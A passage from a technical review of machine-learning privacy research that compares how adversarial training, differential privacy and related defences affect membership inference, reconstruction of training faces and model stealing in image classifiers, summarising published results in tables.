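| Dataset and training | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images | Membership advantage, in points |
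|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distributional | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 34.2 |
| Yale Face, ordinary | 98.3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 11.7 |
| Yale Face, adversarial training | 96.7% | 99.0% | 77.6% | 37.7 |
| Yale Face, interval bounds | 85.8% | 94.4% | 69.7% | 52.1 |
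| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 14.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 90.9% | 96.9% | 68.1% | 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval bounds | 86.3% | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.3 |

The largest increase was on Yale Face, where interval bound propagation multiplied the attacker's advantage by about 4.5. The advantage grew by a factor of up to about 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training also roughly doubled the advantage for a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensor readings, so the effect is not limited to images.

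The three exceptions were the verifiable defences on Fashion-MNIST, which left the attacker with an advantage of 1 to 5 points, compared with 14.2 for the undefended model. The three defended models had not learned their training data well, and classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly even without an attack.

### How robustness gives members away

With adversarial training, a large enough network can learn to withstand attacks on almost all of its training images. The CIFAR-10 model withstood attacks on 96% of training images but only 47% of test images. When an attacker alters a candidate image, the model's confidence therefore stays high for nearly all members but drops sharply for about half of non-members.

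The difference between the two robust accuracies is 49.5 points, close to the attacker's advantage of 51.3. This agrees with the theorem of Yeom and colleagues, in which a gap in robust accuracy equals the advantage of a membership attack. Altering the image was useless against the undefended model because it destroyed the model's confidence on both members and non-members. The share of correct guesses fell from 57.4% to 50.9%.

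However, most of the leak is visible without altering the images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, membership guesses based on the model's confidence were correct 74.9% of the time for unaltered images and 75.7% for altered ones. To check whether each training image has more influence on the adversarially trained model than on the ordinary one, Song and colleagues removed ten images from the training set, retrained the model and recorded how much its confidence on those images changed. They repeated this until they had tested 60 images in six groups. The confidence changed more for the adversarially trained model, which is what greater memorisation would produce.

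Adversarial training also lowers test accuracy, but two of the experiments suggest that the leak is not simply a result of ordinary overfitting. In one, Song and colleagues applied adversarial training to half, three-quarters or all of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained normally on the rest. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at about 100% on training images and 87% to 88% on test images, but the best membership attack improved from 67.2% to 72.2% and then 75.7% correct guesses as the gap in robust accuracy widened from 33 to 49 points. In the other, the ordinary and robust classifiers of smartphone readings had nearly the same gap in clean accuracy (3.4 and 3.6 points), but the attacker's advantage was 10.7 points against the ordinary classifier and 20.3 against the robust one.

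A wider bound increases leakage. With bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best attack's accuracy was 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7%. Leakage also depends on whether the network is large enough to fit all the altered training images. Narrow networks could not fit them and leaked less, and a wider bound needed a wider network. This probably explains the Fashion-MNIST exceptions, since a verifiable defence demands even more capacity. When Song and colleagues applied one of these defences using only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which a network can fit more easily, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% with a bound of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255 the model fitted its training images less well, and the attack's accuracy fell to 72.7%.

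A network can become more robust without leaking more membership information. Song and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that keeps the network's raw scores on altered images statistically similar to those on unaltered ones. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised robust accuracy on test images from 68.1% to 78.7% and reduced the best membership inference attack's accuracy to 51.5%. The best attack on the undefended model, which had almost no robustness, was 57.1% accurate. However, the defended model's clean accuracy was five points lower than the undefended model's. On Yale Face the method helped less, and the attacker's advantage was 2.3 times as large as against the undefended model.

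### Retests with a stronger attack

All of these figures are averages, the kind of measure that Carlini and colleagues later criticised.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined how serious this problem was on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The simple loss attack was right 75.5% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it flagged only 0.14% of members, barely more than chance. The more the model had memorised an image, the less likely the attack was to flag it. Memorised images tend to be unusual, and even a model trained on them is not very confident about them, so a single threshold for all images misses the members most at risk.

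Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with LiRA, which tests each image against shadow models trained with and without it. They trained 128 models for each training method, each on about 30,000 images. They also added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the model's parameters as well as the images during training, so that the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. AWP can be combined with ordinary adversarial training (the row labelled "AWP") or with TRADES.

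| Training | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Members flagged | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 0% | 8.2% | 70.3% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Adversarial training | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 51.3% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% | 49.0% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% | 54.4% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
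| TRADES with AWP | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% | 51.3% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

"Members flagged" is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adversarial training nearly tripled it on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100, so the original finding holds under the stricter test. The practical difference on CIFAR-10 depends on how common members are. If one candidate in ten is a member, about 90% of the images flagged on the ordinary model would be members, compared with 96% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training would therefore make the attacker's claims slightly more reliable while nearly tripling the number of members exposed.

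Li and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that adversarial training generally raised them. It made the most difference to typical images that an ordinary model does not memorise. It barely changed the risk to images that the ordinary model had memorised, since these were already exposed.

The other original claim, that more robust models leak more, holds only in part. Widening the bound within one training method generally increased leakage, as it had in 2019. But changing the method could improve both robustness and privacy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AWP models were more robust than models trained with plain adversarial training, and far fewer of their training examples could be flagged as members. Clean accuracy was almost the same on CIFAR-10, so it does not explain the result there.

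The case for AWP has limits. On CIFAR-10 its leakage averaged 10.6% but varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it leaked less than plain adversarial training but was also slightly less robust. On all three datasets, every robust model leaked more on average than the ordinary model.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, found similar leakage with a larger network. LiRA flagged 20.3% of members for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and 67.2% for their CIFAR-100 models. This is useful confirmation, but it is not independent because the two teams share an author. Luo and Li also do not report the same figures for an undefended model.

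They also tried to reduce the leak by penalising variation in the loss among the images in each training batch. High-loss images are more often heavily memorised, so the penalty is meant to act mainly on them. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the share of members flagged from 20.3% to 12.4% and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-100 the share fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%.

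### How much does generalisation explain?

If the leak comes from poor generalisation, methods that improve generalisation should reduce it. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) tested this on more than 1,000 ordinary models with the same architecture and training images, using LiRA and the same measure as Li and colleagues.

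Leakage rose steadily with the gap between training and test accuracy. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, mirrored or otherwise changed copies of the images, reduced leakage and improved test accuracy. Without it, the attack flagged 19.6% of members and test accuracy was 76.6%. With all the tested augmentations combined, the attack flagged 0.18% of members and test accuracy was 89.2%.

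Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its training images completely, also reduced leakage, but with a larger loss of test accuracy. A model trained to the end had a test accuracy of 76.8%, and the attack flagged 18.3% of its members. Stopping earlier reduced these figures to 72.3% and 4.6%. Stopping earlier still reduced test accuracy to 68.3% and the share of members flagged to 0.16%, which is close to chance.

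The gap in accuracy is still an imprecise guide. Rahmani and colleagues found that leakage could differ by a factor of ten among models with the same gap, and by a factor of up to a hundred among models with the same test accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues propose the ratio of test loss to training loss, which was strongly related to LiRA's success in their experiments. This ratio can reveal overconfidence on training images even when the gap in accuracy looks small.

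Li and colleagues had found less support for the role of generalisation. Across augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap had a correlation of only 0.22 with LiRA's success, compared with 0.71 for a simple attack based on confidence. However, the eight methods in their main CIFAR-10 comparison all had gaps between 6.7 and 7.4 points, so the correlation is weak evidence about the much wider range that Rahmani and colleagues covered. The two results are compatible if a change in the gap from 5 to 25 points has a large effect on attack success and other factors explain the remaining variation.

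None of the 1,000 models was adversarially trained, so the study does not directly show whether better generalisation would remove the extra leakage. Comparing the two studies suggests that it would not remove all of it. One of Rahmani and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 models, trained with cropping and mirroring, classified 92.9% of its training images and 82.4% of test images correctly. Li and colleagues' AWP models, which used the same type of network and about the same number of training images, had almost identical accuracies of 93.2% and 82.6%. LiRA flagged 0.33% of the ordinary model's members and 10.6% of the robust models' members.

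That is a factor of about 30, but the two attacks were not equally strong. Li and colleagues trained their shadow models in the same way as the target. When Rahmani and colleagues did this for one kind of augmentation, the attack became up to five times as effective. When they did it for the full combination of augmentations, the attack unexpectedly became weaker. An attacker can use whichever version works better, and a different attack might do better than either, so leakage could be higher than the 0.18% measured with these attacks.

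The effect of much more training data is less clear. Hayes showed that the size of the training set helps determine whether adversarial training raises or lowers the risk of membership inference. The retests with LiRA all used classifiers of small images and about 30,000 training images, so they do not show how the effect changes with more data. It also remains to be shown whether adversarial training has the same effect on language models, for which membership inference is harder to test properly.

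### Does private training make models easier to fool?

The two defences could also interfere in the opposite direction. The noise in private training might make it easier for small changes to an input to cross the model's decision boundary.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, compared differentially private and ordinary training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The private model, which had an epsilon below 5, classified 96.5% of unaltered test images correctly, 2.6 points fewer than the ordinary model. Under a projected gradient descent attack with a bound of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the private model's accuracy fell to 60.9% and the ordinary model's to 80.4%, a gap of almost 20 points.

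The decision boundary lay about 16% closer to the test images in the private model and was more sharply curved, which fits this result. Adding more noise during training made the model easier to fool. The private model also performed poorly on images with changes that no attacker had designed. On images with artificial fog, its accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary model. So the private model is less stable in general, not only more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

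Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) showed in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* that the extra robustness private models seemed to have in some settings was probably an illusion caused by gradient masking. Projected gradient descent relies on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient is zero or numerically unreliable, so the attack gets stuck even when an adversarial example lies close by.

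Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise and different clipping limits. (The noise is a multiple of the clipping limit, so a higher limit also means more noise.) For one network with high noise and a high clipping limit, the success rate of projected gradient descent levelled off below 100% as the number of steps grew. They then ran the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label and so doesn't need a gradient. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping the wrong label. The table shows how often it succeeded with changes of size 1 and 2 in the 2-norm.

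| Noise multiple and clipping limit | First network, size 1 | First network, size 2 | Second network, size 1 | Second network, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| 1.3 and 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| 1.3 and 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 and 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100% |

Projected gradient descent had levelled off on the second network, which had the highest noise and clipping limit, but this network was in fact among the easiest to fool. Many of its gradients were exactly zero and others were extremely large, as expected with gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on other models also fooled it easily.

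Even an attack that usually works well against defences can overstate a model's robustness in this way. Boenisch and colleagues built one private model to show the problem. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change needed changes of size 1.34 to fool it every time, but only 1.20 for the ordinary model, so the private model looked more robust. It was actually less robust, since the boundary attack, with changes of size 1, fooled it 95.3% of the time and the ordinary model only 19.1% of the time.

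The table also shows that private training does not always reduce robustness. With a clipping limit of 1, the private models were easier to fool with small changes but somewhat harder to fool with larger ones. Robustness fell severely only with the higher limit. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* had also found that raising the limit together with the noise reduced robustness further.

According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Zhang and Bu (2023) show that differentially private models can also be adversarially robust. The differences Boenisch and colleagues found between training settings make this plausible. If so, the fragility comes from how developers usually train private models, not from the privacy guarantee.

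Private training is hard to combine with adversarial training without losing accuracy. When Luo and Li combined them on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%. Their noise multiplier was 0.05, far below the 1.3 that Tursynbek and colleagues used, so the formal privacy guarantee would also have been very weak. These results are for one configuration, and better-chosen settings might reduce accuracy less.

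### Bayesian networks

Some changes to a model affect its vulnerability to either adversarial examples or membership inference without much effect on the other. A Bayesian neural network is designed to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, which should make it less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, Galinkin (2021) approximated such networks using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Galinkin compared Bayesian and ordinary versions of two networks, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

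Membership inference was more accurate on the Bayesian version in all four cases. The increase ranged from 0.8 points for the smaller network on MNIST to 10.9 points for the larger one. Galinkin suggests that the Bayesian networks are noticeably more confident on training images than on new ones, a difference that membership attacks use.

The Bayesian networks showed no such increase in vulnerability to adversarial examples. Two attacks were run on each of four pairs of networks, and the Bayesian version was harder to fool in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences were small, and each success rate comes from only 100 attempts, so Galinkin reasonably treats the two kinds of network as about equally vulnerable. The membership inference results are also averages, from untuned networks, and they do not show whether an attacker could identify more members at a low false-positive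 rate.

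## Experiments on adversarial robustness and the reconstruction of training images

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the people in the training data look like, so adversarial training could affect it differently from membership inference. The first experiments, on CIFAR-10, suggested that adversarial training makes this attack easier too. Later studies of face-recognition models found that, among models trained without adversarial training, robustness also predicts how well faces can be reconstructed. The strength of this relationship depends on the attack and on how researchers judge whether a reconstructed face is correct.

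### How the attack draws a face

The usual target is a model $T$ that assigns each photograph to one of several hundred known people. The attacker has its parameters and an image generator, a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $w$ into a picture of a face. Changing the numbers changes the face. The attacker wants the numbers for which the target is most confident that the picture shows person $y$. Ho and colleagues write the search as

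$$w^* = \arg\min_w \Big(-\log P_T\big(y \mid G(w)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w)\Big)$$

The first term falls as the target's confidence rises. The second term penalises unrealistic pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each step, the attacker uses the target's gradient to find which change to the picture would raise the confidence. The attacker then works back through the generator to find the matching change in $w$, and adjusts $w$ slightly.

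The most common version for high-resolution faces is the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA). Its generator is trained on public photographs of people who are not in the target model's training data. The attacker samples starting faces, adjusts them for 50 steps and selects the best results.

The search resembles projected gradient descent, except that the attacker has no photograph of the person to start from. The attacker can change the image by any amount, as long as the generator can produce the result.

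Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten reconstruction attacks in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, and none recovered a training set exactly. Most captured general information about the data. The reconstructions matched a smaller share of the training images as the training set grew.

### Early evidence from CIFAR-10

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) were the first to report that adversarial training helps this attacker. They compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with an adversarially trained one. In their simplest attack, they started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise the model's score for a class such as bird. An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, while the adversarially trained network, which had the same architecture, took 1,136. Its final images were clearer and showed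 a single animal, whereas those from the ordinary network were full of repeated patterns.

Their explanation is that an ordinary model has adversarial examples close to almost any starting image. The attacker's search finds one of these and reaches high confidence without producing an image of a bird, which reveals little about the training data. Adversarial training removes the nearby examples, so the attacker has to make changes that people can recognise.

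Two other attacks fit this account. One worked on a coarse version of the image before adding detail, which filters out fine patterns. This improved reconstructions from the ordinary models but not from the robust one. The other attack used a generator, which, against an ordinary model, soon learned to fool the target by adding a little noise. Its pictures therefore reflected the attacker's own images more than the target's training data.

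This evidence is thin because Mejia and colleagues judged most of the results by eye. They did measure the pixel distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training image, which averaged 82.4 for the robust network and 97.1 for the ordinary one of the same design, but they used the target model's own features to decide which training image was nearest. The robust network had also trained for twice as long and overfitted more, which could explain some of the difference. Its accuracy was 99.7% on training images and 78.5% on new ones, compared with 95.7% and 84.9% for the ordinary network.

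### Is memorisation the cause?

Many defences against inversion are meant to make a model's internal signals depend less on its training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer, challenges the reasoning behind them with three experiments on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. Unless stated otherwise, the attack accuracies below come from an ordinarily trained evaluation classifier.

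The first experiment measured the dependence at four depths in the network with a statistic called HSIC, which is low when two quantities are nearly unrelated. In an undefended model, HSIC was about 72 at every depth, and PPA's attack accuracy was 88.2%. A defence called TL-DMI keeps the early layers of a publicly pre-trained network fixed and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. TL-DMI left the HSIC values almost unchanged but cut attack accuracy to 19.0%.

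Another defence, BiDO, penalises HSIC directly. With its usual settings it did not lower the HSIC values, and attack accuracy was 78.0%. When Torp and colleagues changed the settings, the values at the first three depths fell below 10, yet attack accuracy rose to 81.5%. The value at the last depth stayed near 72, so dependence at that depth could still matter. But TL-DMI also left that value unchanged and still protected the photographs well.

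Next, they trained a model on randomly shuffled labels. No rule connects the faces to such labels, so the model can only memorize them. It gave the assigned label for 99.6% of its training photographs and the correct one for 0.1% of new photographs. PPA failed against this model. They measured this with FaceNet, another face-recognition network, which represents pictures of the same person by nearby points. The distance between a reconstruction and the nearest training photograph in its class was 1.249 with shuffled labels and 0.768 with correct ones.

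Memorisation is therefore not enough for inversion to succeed. Each shuffled label covers many different people, so there is no common face for the attack to find. The memorised photographs are still not private, because the same model would be an easy target for membership inference. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model gives the recorded label would have an advantage of 99.5 points.

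Finally, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph, in the same positions each time, and trained a model on what remained. Its test accuracy was 91.0%, and PPA's attack accuracy against it was 59.2%. The figures were 91.7% and 63.4% for an undefended model trained on whole photographs but stopped early. Deleting almost all the pixels therefore gave little more protection than giving up a similar amount of accuracy by stopping training early.

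This result is less surprising than the percentage makes it sound. The photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels, so about 1,100 pixels remained in each, slightly more than in a whole CIFAR-10 image. The deletion procedure had also kept the pixels most useful for telling people apart, and the generator could fill in the rest from patterns common to all faces. Torp and colleagues draw a narrower lesson about formal guarantees. Under some published bounds, the deleted pixels would count as perfectly private, but those bounds assume that the attacker has no outside information, which a generator provides.

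Together, the experiments are a good argument against memorisation as the main cause of inversion. They provide less evidence about the rival view that overfitting and memorisation link privacy attacks in general.

### Fragile features and private faces

Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on which features a model uses. If a model recognises someone by the shape of the nose and jaw, the attack has to draw that nose and jaw to raise the model's confidence. If the model relies on non-robust features instead, faint patterns can raise its confidence, and the reconstructed face need not resemble anyone in particular. Anything that makes a model easier to fool with small changes should therefore also make its training data harder to reconstruct.

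They tested this on 18 models trained on FaceScrub or CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. Some models were undefended, and the others used TL-DMI, BiDO or MID, a defence that penalises the amount of information about the image in the model's internal signals. Robust accuracy under the usual bound of 8/255 was at or near zero for all 18, so they measured it under smaller bounds of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest of these is smaller than 1/255, the smallest change in colour that an ordinary image file can record.

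A regression then predicted each model's attack accuracy from its clean accuracy and the three robust accuracies. The fit was close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. A linear version fitted almost as well, at 0.93. Clean accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. On FaceScrub, for example, the undefended model had a robust accuracy of 89.9% at a bound of 0.0005 and an attack accuracy of 88.2%, while the TL-DMI model had a robust accuracy of 0% at the same bound and an attack accuracy of 19.0%.

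A regression with four predictors can fit 18 related models well partly by chance. The relation was also weaker for IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. Its pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.84, and only 0.63 in the straight-line version.

Because a correlation cannot show what causes what, Torp and colleagues also manipulated the features directly. Their method reverses adversarial training:

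$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y'\big)\Big], \qquad y' \ne y$$

At each step, training takes a photograph of one person, say Alice, and computes a tiny alteration that pushes the current model towards answering "Bob". The reversed version then adjusts the model to answer "Bob", so the model learns to use the alteration and disregard the visible face. Ordinary adversarial training would adjust it to answer "Alice" despite the alteration. The first term keeps the model accurate on unaltered photographs, and $\lambda$ again sets the weight of the second.

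They trained ten models on FaceScrub and applied the reversed method to five of them, chosen at random. PPA's attack accuracy averaged 84% on the ordinary models and 6.5% on those trained with the reversed method. In their main comparison, clean accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 93.9%. Robust accuracy under the bound of 0.00001 was far lower, at 11.9% compared with 96.0% for the undefended model.

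Random assignment shows that the extra training term caused the drop in attack accuracy, but not how. The term may have removed visible features from the model, or it may have left them in place and given PPA poor gradients. Some results in the same study point to the second possibility. Against one reversed model trained on CelebA, attack accuracy was 8.6% with PPA and 38.9% with IF-GMI, so at least part of the apparent privacy was due to PPA's failure.

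### Adapting the attack to the defence

Research on adversarial examples had shown that a defence can look strong only because it was tested with an attack poorly suited to it. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) applied this lesson to model inversion in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They compared 13 training conditions: no defence, eight published defences, the reversed method, adversarial training at two strengths, and MixUp, which trains a model on blends of two images and their labels.

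They made two simple changes to PPA, a step size ten times as large and a different loss function. The defence NegLS shows why the loss matters. It makes a model overconfident, and an attack that only tries to raise confidence has little left to do once confidence is high. With the ordinary loss for classifiers, known as cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the raw score of the target person is

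$$p - q$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence and $q$ is the value that the attack aims for, normally 1. At a confidence of 0.999 the gradient has a size of only 0.001. In one of their versions, Smith and colleagues set $q$ to about 1.05, which no confidence can reach. The size is then about 0.051, some fifty times as large, and the attack goes on improving the face. Their other version used plain cross-entropy with the larger step.

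The table gives attack accuracy for one network architecture on FaceScrub. "Best attack" is the most successful of standard PPA and the two adapted versions.

| Training | Standard PPA | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
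| Reversed adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Attack accuracy rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 in every condition except the reversed method. NegLS had looked better than TL-DMI but turned out worse. Its inventors had tried other loss functions and larger steps, but had not combined cross-entropy with a larger step. Trap-MID plants artificial patterns in the model to draw the search away from real faces. Its inventors had tested it against attackers who knew about the patterns, yet two generic changes to the attack more than doubled the leakage.

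The defences still had some effect, since the undefended model leaked more than any defended model under the best attack. Part of the increase reflects the weakness of standard PPA, because leakage rose for undefended models too. The same changes seldom improved IF-GMI. The main exception was again NegLS, against which IF-GMI's attack accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. On CelebA, the adapted versions of PPA raised attack accuracy against NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

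The reversed method withstood both changes, but Smith and colleagues had not designed those changes for that method. An attack built specifically against it might do better.

### When two evaluators disagree

Smith and colleagues also gave the same reconstructed faces to a second classifier, which they had adversarially trained. It recognised 93.3% of real test photographs from FaceScrub, close to the standard evaluator's 96.9%, but the two classifiers' results on the reconstructed faces differed sharply.

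| Training | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance | FaceNet distance, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 | 0.712 |
| Adversarial training, bound 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, bound 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 | 0.829 |

All columns except the last refer to standard PPA. The adversarially trained models leaked less than the undefended one when measured with the standard evaluator, the opposite of what Mejia and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. They leaked about twice as much when measured with the robust evaluator.

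The standard evaluator probably exaggerates leakage from undefended models. Even MaxViT, an evaluator of a very different design, accepted 74% of the failed reconstructions that Ho and colleagues made from an ordinary model, but only 0.2% of ordinary photographs of strangers. Wen and colleagues produced images that resembled random noise, yet an evaluator assigned them to the intended class with more than 90% confidence.

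The robust evaluator could similarly favour adversarially trained targets. It was trained by the same method, with the same bound as the more strongly trained target, so it may respond to the same exaggerated features. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as ground truth.

FaceNet distance does not confirm that adversarial training doubles the leakage. Under standard PPA, the mildly trained model's faces were the closest to real training photographs and the strongly trained model's were the furthest away. Under the best attack, the undefended model's faces were the closest. Human judges, or a general-purpose model like the one Ho and colleagues used, would provide a more independent measure. Without one, it is unclear whether adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct.

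### How far robustness predicts leakage

Torp and colleagues expected their regression to fail for defences that disrupt the attack's gradients, such as NegLS and Trap-MID. Smith and colleagues tested this by applying the published coefficients to 32 models from eight training conditions not used in the original fit. The pseudo-$R^2$ was only 0.317. Both NegLS models and adversarially trained models leaked less than predicted.

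The regression failed for the adversarially trained models because it had to extrapolate far beyond its data. At the bound of 0.0025, these models had robust accuracies between 63% and 89%, while none of the original 18 models exceeded 19.4%.

Smith and colleagues then fitted new coefficients to 16 models, which were either undefended or defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested those coefficients on the same 32 other models.

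| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 models | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Standard | Standard | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted | Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Best | Standard | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted | Best | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Refitting alone, before any change to the attack or the evaluator, produced about two-thirds of the improvement in pseudo-$R^2$, so those two changes should be compared with a baseline of 0.598 rather than 0.317. The changes did help, particularly by halving the typical error (the root mean square error). The robust evaluator contributed more than the adapted attacks but, unlike them, it may favour robust targets.

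The refitted regression also differs from the published one. Clean accuracy had almost no weight in the published regression but a large weight in the new fits with the standard evaluator. The coefficient for the smallest bound changed from positive to negative. While the predictions for the 32 other models improved, the fit to the original 16 fell from 0.818 to 0.672. Robustness seems to be a useful rough predictor of reconstruction, but these studies have not established a stable formula.

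Some individual models do not fit the explanation well either, since a model can evidently be very fragile and still reveal its training faces. The TL-DMI and Trap-MID models in the table of attack accuracies were about equally fragile, with a robust accuracy of zero at the two larger bounds and roughly 85% at the smallest. Yet the best attack succeeded 45.9% of the time on TL-DMI and 87.3% on Trap-MID. The gap was similar with the robust evaluator, at 33.8% for TL-DMI and 65.5% for Trap-MID.

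Smith and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the general pattern. A generator can change a face only in certain ways, such as widening the nose, and cannot make most arbitrary changes to the pixels. The gradients of robust models tend to point towards visible changes that the generator can make, so the attack can follow them. In plots, the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose and mouth. The NegLS model's gradients did too, even though standard PPA had an attack accuracy of only 10.5% against it. This fits the later success of the adapted attack. However, a direct measure of how well a model's gradients match what the generator can draw predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085 on the 32 models.

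The relation has so far been found only for faces. Torp and colleagues also tried the reversed method on photographs of dogs, but left those models out of the regression. Every attack in the regression had full access to the target's parameters, and the 16 models in the refitted version represent only four training conditions. Attackers who can only send queries cannot compute the target's gradients directly. Researchers have tested query-only inversion attacks mainly on low-resolution images, and whether robustness predicts what these attacks can reconstruct is an open question.

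## Experiments on adversarial robustness and model stealing

An attacker who can only send queries may be able to copy the whole model. Adversarial training could make this easier or harder, because it changes the outputs the attacker uses to train the copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested this on image classifiers and found that adversarially trained models were usually easier to copy. The effect was small when the attacker could send many queries. No one appears to have directly replicated the comparison in 2025 or 2026. Researchers know more about whether a copy of a robust model is also robust.

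### How an attacker copies a model

*PRADA* (2018) describes a general procedure for model stealing. The attacker queries the target model with unlabelled inputs, chooses an architecture for the copy and trains it on the target's outputs. Many attacks then use the copy to generate new inputs, query the target on those and train the copy again, repeating these steps until the query budget runs out.

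If the target returns confidence scores, the copy can learn to reproduce all of them. With $f_k(x)$ for the target's score for class $k$ and $\hat f_k(x)$ for the copy's, training minimises

$$-\sum_{x}\sum_k f_k(x)\,\log \hat f_k(x)$$

If the target returns only a label, $f_k(x)$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. Scores contain more information. If the target scores an image as 70% truck and 25% car, the attacker learns that these two classes are close together at that point, which the label "truck" would not show.

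The attacker can then measure the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target on test images. Neither measure involves altered images, so robust accuracy needs a separate test. A copy can agree with its target on most test images and still give different answers on slightly altered versions of them, so an attacker can steal a model's accuracy without stealing its robustness.

### Are adversarially trained models easier to steal?

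Khaled and colleagues trained target models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST and attacked them with Knockoff Nets, which queries a target with public images of other things and trains a copy on its outputs. They sent shrunken ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 and SVHN targets and pictures of clothing to the MNIST target. The targets returned confidence scores for every class. The copies had a different architecture from the targets, and the attacks used up to 50,000 queries.

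The table shows their results on SVHN, where they compared one ordinary target model with eight adversarially trained ones. Four were trained on adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent and four on examples made by the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The bounds ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Queries | Ordinary target: copy's accuracy | Agreement | Robust targets: copies' average accuracy | Average agreement | Range of agreement |
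|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 59.7–65.8% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6–78.7% |
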